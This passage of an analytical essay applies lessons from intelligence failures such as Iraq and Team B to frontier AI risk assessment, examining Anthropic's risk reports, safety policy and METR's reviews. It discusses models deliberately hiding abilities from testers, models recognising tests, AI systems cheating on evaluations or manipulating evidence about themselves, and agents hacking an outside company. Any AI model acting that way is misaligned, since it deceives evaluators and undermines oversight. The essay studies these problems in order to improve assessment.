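| 5. Count independent sources | Almost 100 reports on Iraq's mobile laboratories came from one man | Tracing sources is slow, and companies may refuse to reveal them |
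| 6. Have reviewers of differing views look for errors in both directions | Team B's organizers chose people who already thought the estimates too low | Few experts are both well informed and independent |
| 7. Report probability apart from severity | Under the one percent doctrine, the size of a disaster made up for weak evidence of it | "2%" may sound reassuring even when the harm would be enormous |
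| 8. Let decision-makers set the bar for action | Some analysts leaned toward the worst case on Iraq to protect troops, and the estimate did not disclose it | Leaders may set the bar to suit themselves |
| 9. Date every precaution for review | American and British agencies did not reassess Iraq when inspectors found no active programs | A review can end a precaution that was working |

### Applying the steps to AI

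The labels in the second step describe the kind of evidence, not the chance of harm. AI agents hacking an outside company is an observed threat, because OpenAI's agents did it in July 2026. A model hiding a dangerous ability from its testers is an inferred threat if the evidence comes from experiments that researchers designed to encourage this behavior. An observed threat may be unlikely to recur once developers have fixed its cause, and a conceivable one may be quite likely. But readers can see from the label what the estimate is based on. The 1999 missile estimate's statement that Iraq "could" test an ICBM gave readers less of this information.

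Tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in biology show why assessors should decide in advance what a result would mean. Experts used the model on research problems, one of them involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results without it, compared with 8.4 days for results produced with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but wanted to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold." Without an answer, readers can cite either the 15 days or the 3 out of 10, depending on how worried they already are. Assessors should say beforehand which results would make them more worried and which would make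 them less.

It can be hard to tell whether sources are independent. METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. METR relied mainly on one test, in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. An assessor who treats METR's summary and Anthropic's own account as independent sources therefore counts some information twice.

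In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic called it "very unlikely" that its models had severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It gave four arguments, each of which alone made such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but they could all fail together if they all assume that models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

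Outside reviewers face limits too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto or redact the reviewers' work for METR, and that they had based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But outsiders would probably never see a review that a company had vetoed. METR's reviews have also concentrated on whether Anthropic's reassurances were justified. Someone should also check for overstated threats, for instance by asking whether the filters block useful biology research without making an attack much harder.

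Anthropic's ratings also combine things that the seventh step would separate. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the move from "very low" to "low" misalignment risk to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic thought a catastrophe had become more probable or had only lost confidence in its earlier estimate. "About 0.5%, but possibly anywhere from 0.1% to 3%" would give the estimate and the uncertainty separately, and a description of the harm could follow.

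### A worked example

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that someone will use a new model to carry out a disastrous attack on public infrastructure within a year. The assessor's team then lists eight ways it could happen, such as blacking out a region or contaminating a city's water, and gives each a 1% chance. No single figure looks alarming, but if at most one of the attacks could happen, the total chance of an attack is 8%. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^8, or about 7.7%. The eight estimates are consistent with the original 2% only if the scenarios overlap heavily, so that most of them describe the same attack in different ways.

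If the team has learned nothing new, the assessor should keep the total at 2% and lower the estimate for each scenario. Reserving half a percentage point for unlisted attacks leaves 1.5% for the eight scenarios, or just under 0.2% each. Setting the total first prevents the distortion that affected Tetlock's experts, who also scaled their figures down, but only after detailed scenarios had inflated one side of the comparison.

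Alternatively, the list may include threats that the first estimate missed. Suppose the assessor had already considered six of the scenarios, but the blackout and one other were new, and specific evidence supports giving each of those two 1%. The six familiar scenarios then get 0.25% each, for a total of 1.5%. Adding 2% for the new ones and 0.5% for the unlisted ones makes 4%. The assessor has doubled the estimate and should write down the evidence for doing so, since the team finding a blackout easy to picture is not enough to justify it.

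The 1% for a blackout consists of a 10% chance that the model can disable a power grid's controls without expert help and, if it can, a 10% chance that someone uses it to do so within the year. The assessor can test the first part. Suppose a capability evaluation detects the ability 70% of the time when it is there, and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it is not. By Bayes' rule:

P(able | negative result) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 3.6%

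P(able | positive result) = (0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 44%

A negative result cuts the chance of a blackout to about 0.4% and the total from 4% to about 3.4%. A positive result raises the chance of a blackout to 4.4% and the total to 7.4%. Even after a positive result, the model probably lacks the ability, because among 100 such models, the test would correctly flag 7 and wrongly flag 9.

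Now suppose that a model with this ability would cause an expected loss of $1 billion if the company did nothing. A $20 million filter that would prevent the loss is worthwhile if the chance that the model has the ability exceeds 2%, so the company should install it even after a negative result. Postponing the release would cost $200 million, which is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds 20%, as it does after a positive result. After a negative result, the assessor can therefore report the chance as 3.6% without needing to exaggerate it to get the filter installed.

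### When the model may be hiding its ability

A capable model might deliberately fail the test. Assume a model hiding its ability behaves exactly like a harmless one, so it also sets off the alarm by accident 10% of the time. The table shows what happens to the 10% starting estimate.

| Share of capable models that hide it | Chance of detecting the ability | Estimate after a negative result | Estimate after a positive result |
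|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 3.6% | 44% |
| Half | 40% | 6.9% | 31% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Concealment makes a negative result less reassuring, as it does in a search for hidden weapons. In the last row the result gives no reassurance at all, but it does not raise the estimate in any row. An assessor who reports more than 10% because the model "must be hiding something" is reasoning as Team B did about the missing anti-submarine system. The possibility of hiding also makes a positive result weaker evidence, since a larger share of the alarms will be false.

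The exception is a model that hides its ability so carefully that it never sets off the alarm, even by accident, like a suspiciously spotless weapons site. A negative result would then raise the estimate from 10% to 11%, but testers could argue this only if they knew how often harmless models set off the alarm.

A better response is to look for signs that a model is hiding its abilities. Evidence that a model had failed on purpose would be good reason to raise the estimate. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also caught many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether anything could make the results misleading. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable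 models would take considerable work.

The problem grows when AI systems help produce the assessments. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version of its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, Anthropic warns that AI could then manipulate the evidence about itself, and recommends "very high evidentiary standards." In Anthropic's August report, Claude reviews the misalignment assessment. This can help find mistakes, but Claude is hardly an independent source on its own safety.

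### "Cannot rule out"

Anthropic has openly used a reversed burden of proof as a rule for action. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from certain thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

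In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not determined that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that the company "could not rule out the need". Opus 4 had done clearly better than an earlier model on tests related to such weapons, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic had decided to strengthen the protections on its next most advanced model before it knew whether they would be necessary, partly to get practice.

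The main protection was a set of AI filters that scanned users' inputs and the model's outputs and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic expected the filters to block some legitimate requests and moderately increase its computing costs. It offered exemptions to users it had vetted, and said it might turn the protections off if it found that the model didn't need them.

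A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was puzzled about how a model that had reached the threshold differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. Saying that a model has reached the threshold expresses a belief about the model, while treating it as if it had is a decision about what to do. Anthropic distinguished the two by calling the release with ASL-3 measures "precautionary and provisional". But it did not give a probability, and one reader could take "cannot rule out" to mean 1% while another took it to mean 60%.

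The standard needs a number because no test can bring a probability to zero. In the worked example, two independent negative results would lower the 10% estimate to 1.2%, and five would lower it to 0.05%. If "rule out" means below 5%, one negative result is enough when models do not hide their abilities, but not when half of the capable models would hide theirs. If it means zero, testing is pointless because no result could change what the company does.

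By February 2026 Anthropic was describing a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic (2026) could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. In signal detection terms, the quick tests no longer separated low-risk models from high-risk ones, and moving the threshold would not fix that. Anthropic kept the safeguards but admitted that its uncertainty made a weak case for other companies and governments to act. Its precaution does not seem to have made the threat look larger to them.

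The provisional measure has since become a standing one. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it judged Mythos 5.1 able to help make known weapons. Three weeks later, it wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it would "treat" that model as having the same ability. Readers cannot tell whether the two verbs express different levels of confidence. Keeping the protections may well be right, since these models are much more capable than Opus 4. A fixed review date would have prompted Anthropic to explain when its reason for keeping them changed from doubt to evidence.

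### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI-accelerated research had been met, because of what it expected from future models. Version 3.4 of its policy requires that the rate of progress has doubled, that automation is a "plausible" cause, and that continuing the trend seems "likely" to speed up progress even more.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic explains that if a normal year's work is equivalent to using 9 times as much computing power, a doubled year would be equivalent to using 81 times as much. The conditions also require different strengths of evidence, since something can be plausible without being likely. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore disagree about whether the company has met the threshold.

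The best argument for acting on expectations comes from Anthropic's filings with U.S. securities regulators, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares. On October 26 the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later it added that this had already happened. Test scores show faster progress only after researchers have finished the work that produced it, so a company that waits for the scores will install its safeguards late.

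Expectations are also harder to check. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Mythos 5.2 did not itself meet the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain. METR had also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Zinner points out that these statements are compatible with the announcement, because they concern a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR said Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing some evidence, including forecasts for future models. Nobody outside the company can therefore check the prediction later, which was also the problem with the Rumsfeld Commission's five-year timelines.

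Mowshowitz made the opposite objection, arguing that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as crossing the threshold. He had already said in his commentary on the August report that companies should honor their thresholds even when a crossing seems harmless, though he expected them to change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. His rule would make it harder for a company to explain away inconvenient results. It works best if crossing a threshold triggers a precaution without requiring anyone to declare the model dangerous, because otherwise assessors will have to choose between breaking the rule and overstating the threat.

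So far the announcement has changed little that outsiders can see. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". Anthropic's plans for this threshold include keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people or models. These measures make sense whether the chance of rapid acceleration is 20% or 80%, so Anthropic could have justified them without saying it had met the threshold.

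### Who should have to prove what?

A reversed burden of proof, which presumes a threat exists until it is disproved, is unsound as a rule for belief because it replaces evidence with a high starting probability. As a rule for action, it can mean only that precautions are taken even when the probability of a threat is low. For example, a company might keep a filter in place until the chance of a dangerous ability falls below 2%. This requires evidence of safety, but assessors can still honestly report a 3.6% chance while the filter stays in place. Drug regulators similarly require manufacturers to show that a new drug is safe, without assuming that every untested drug is poisonous.

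Developers are also in the best position to supply the evidence, because they control access to their models and know how they trained them. If critics had to prove a danger first, a company could protect itself by running fewer tests. Anthropic accepts this reasoning in its recommendations for the whole industry, under which a developer "should make a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

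But a burden of proof is fair only if someone can meet it. A drug company can finish its trials before the drug goes on sale, whereas laboratory studies of AI have finished only after stronger models were available. Iraq had no weapons to hand over, and for years its denials counted against it. If no feasible test could satisfy the assessors, reversing the burden amounts to a ban. People who want a ban should argue for it openly rather than impose it through a standard of evidence.

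The burden also becomes harder to meet as the danger grows. Anthropic found the ASL-3 protections manageable, but for more capable models it cites the research organization RAND's judgment that security against the most skilled government hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in believing this, but precautions against one danger can indeed increase another.

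Finally, people who act as if a threat is real can come to believe that it is. On Iraq, a reasonable hypothesis became a presumption over several years without anyone deciding it should. Staff who work every day with safeguards against a dangerous AI ability might likewise start talking as if someone had proved it exists. Reporting the ability's probability separately from the safeguards in each assessment would make that drift visible.

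On balance, a reversed burden of proof makes sense for precautions that do little harm and are easy to undo, provided someone has stated what evidence would end them. Biological filters mostly meet these conditions. Wars and permanent halts to research don't, so anyone proposing one should have to compare the damage it would do with the probability and size of the harm it is meant to prevent.

### Current rules

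Since Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. The policies have also influenced the European Union's AI Act and laws in California and New York, which have begun to require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

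Companies are best at the first step. Anthropic's August report included an explicit argument that its list of threats was sufficient, which critics can challenge. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets thresholds for threats that it considers plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be immediate or irreversible. It keeps a second list of threats, such as models that deliberately underperform, which it studies without setting formal thresholds. This resembles the distinction between observed, inferred and conceivable threats, and lets a company investigate a possibility without saying it is probable.

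The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to the full procedure. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to look for risks beyond a fixed list, write scenarios for each risk, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They also define in advance which levels of risk they will accept, with a safety margin for uncertainty. The margin belongs there because it makes the company act sooner without changing the estimate. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least once a year. But a company can satisfy the code with ratings in words rather than numbers, and it does not have to check whether the estimates for its separate scenarios add up to a believable total.

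Government institutes mostly provide evidence and let others decide how much is enough to act on. The UK's AI Security Institute contributed tests to Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2, which gives readers another source that does not profit from the model's release. Intelligence analysts report to leaders elsewhere in government, whereas assessors in an AI company work for the executives who make that decision and benefit from selling the model. Anthropic itself says the best solution is probably for third parties to judge whether developers' arguments are good enough.

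In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside audits, and evaluators who work inside companies with access like that of employees. He also wants limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, according to the company's record of policy changes. These measures could make assessments more independent, but they don't require reviewers to have differing views or to look for overstated dangers.

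Companies set dates for their reports more reliably than for their precautions. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows how it could set dates for precautions too. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding ways around its own biological filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so, with a deadline of January 1, 2027. It said that it had "moderate confidence" of success, and later reported that it had finished on October 6. By contrast, Anthropic said that the "temporarily wider safety margin" for Opus 5.5's cybersecurity filters would last while it worked to reduce false alarms. That gives a condition for ending the precaution but no date, and adding one would show whether the company was making progress.

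Regular reviews can also reveal that a precaution is too weak. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company retroactively worsened its assessment of known biological and chemical weapons after discovering the eleven-month gap in its filters. Scheduled checks of the filters' coverage every three months would probably have made the gap much shorter.

### Could restraint bring back missed threats?

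The most serious objection to this procedure is that it could make assessors complacent. Before 2001, aviation analysts listed a suicide hijacking as a possible threat but called it unlikely, and nobody set out to look for signs of it. If an AI assessor writes "0.2%" beside a scenario, readers may likewise not look for signs of it. The procedure therefore needs a rule that somebody will look for early signs of any sufficiently severe threat, even if it is only conceivable. Looking usually takes little effort, and assessors can revise the estimate if they find something.

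Estimating the total first could also lock in a mistake. Before 2026, researchers who extrapolated from the recent past expected AI to speed up AI research only modestly, and they were apparently wrong. A company might set a low total on purpose and then lower its estimates for alarming scenarios to fit, however many it considered. Publishing the first estimate and every later change, with reasons, would make this easier to spot, and so would including at least one reviewer who thinks the total is too low.

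A company that releases models every few weeks cannot repeat all nine steps each time, because they take too much work. The August report ran to 186 pages, and METR made its observations about Mythos 5.2 nearly seven weeks before Anthropic published them. A developer could repeat all the steps for new kinds of threat, and otherwise report only what has changed since the last assessment. That would save time, but small changes can accumulate. Mowshowitz worries that a series of modest improvements will make a model dangerous, and that Anthropic's methods may not detect this in advance.

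How well the procedure would work is also uncertain. Experiments support making separate probabilities consistent with a total, but the case for putting dates on precautions rests on history and common sense. Intelligence agencies adopted the analysis of competing hypotheses for similar reasons, and in a later experiment it made analysts' probabilities less coherent. To avoid adopting another untested method, AI companies and institutes could randomly assign some assessors to use the nine steps and others to work as they do now. They could then score both groups on questions whose answers will be known within months, such as whether a new model will pass a particular test.
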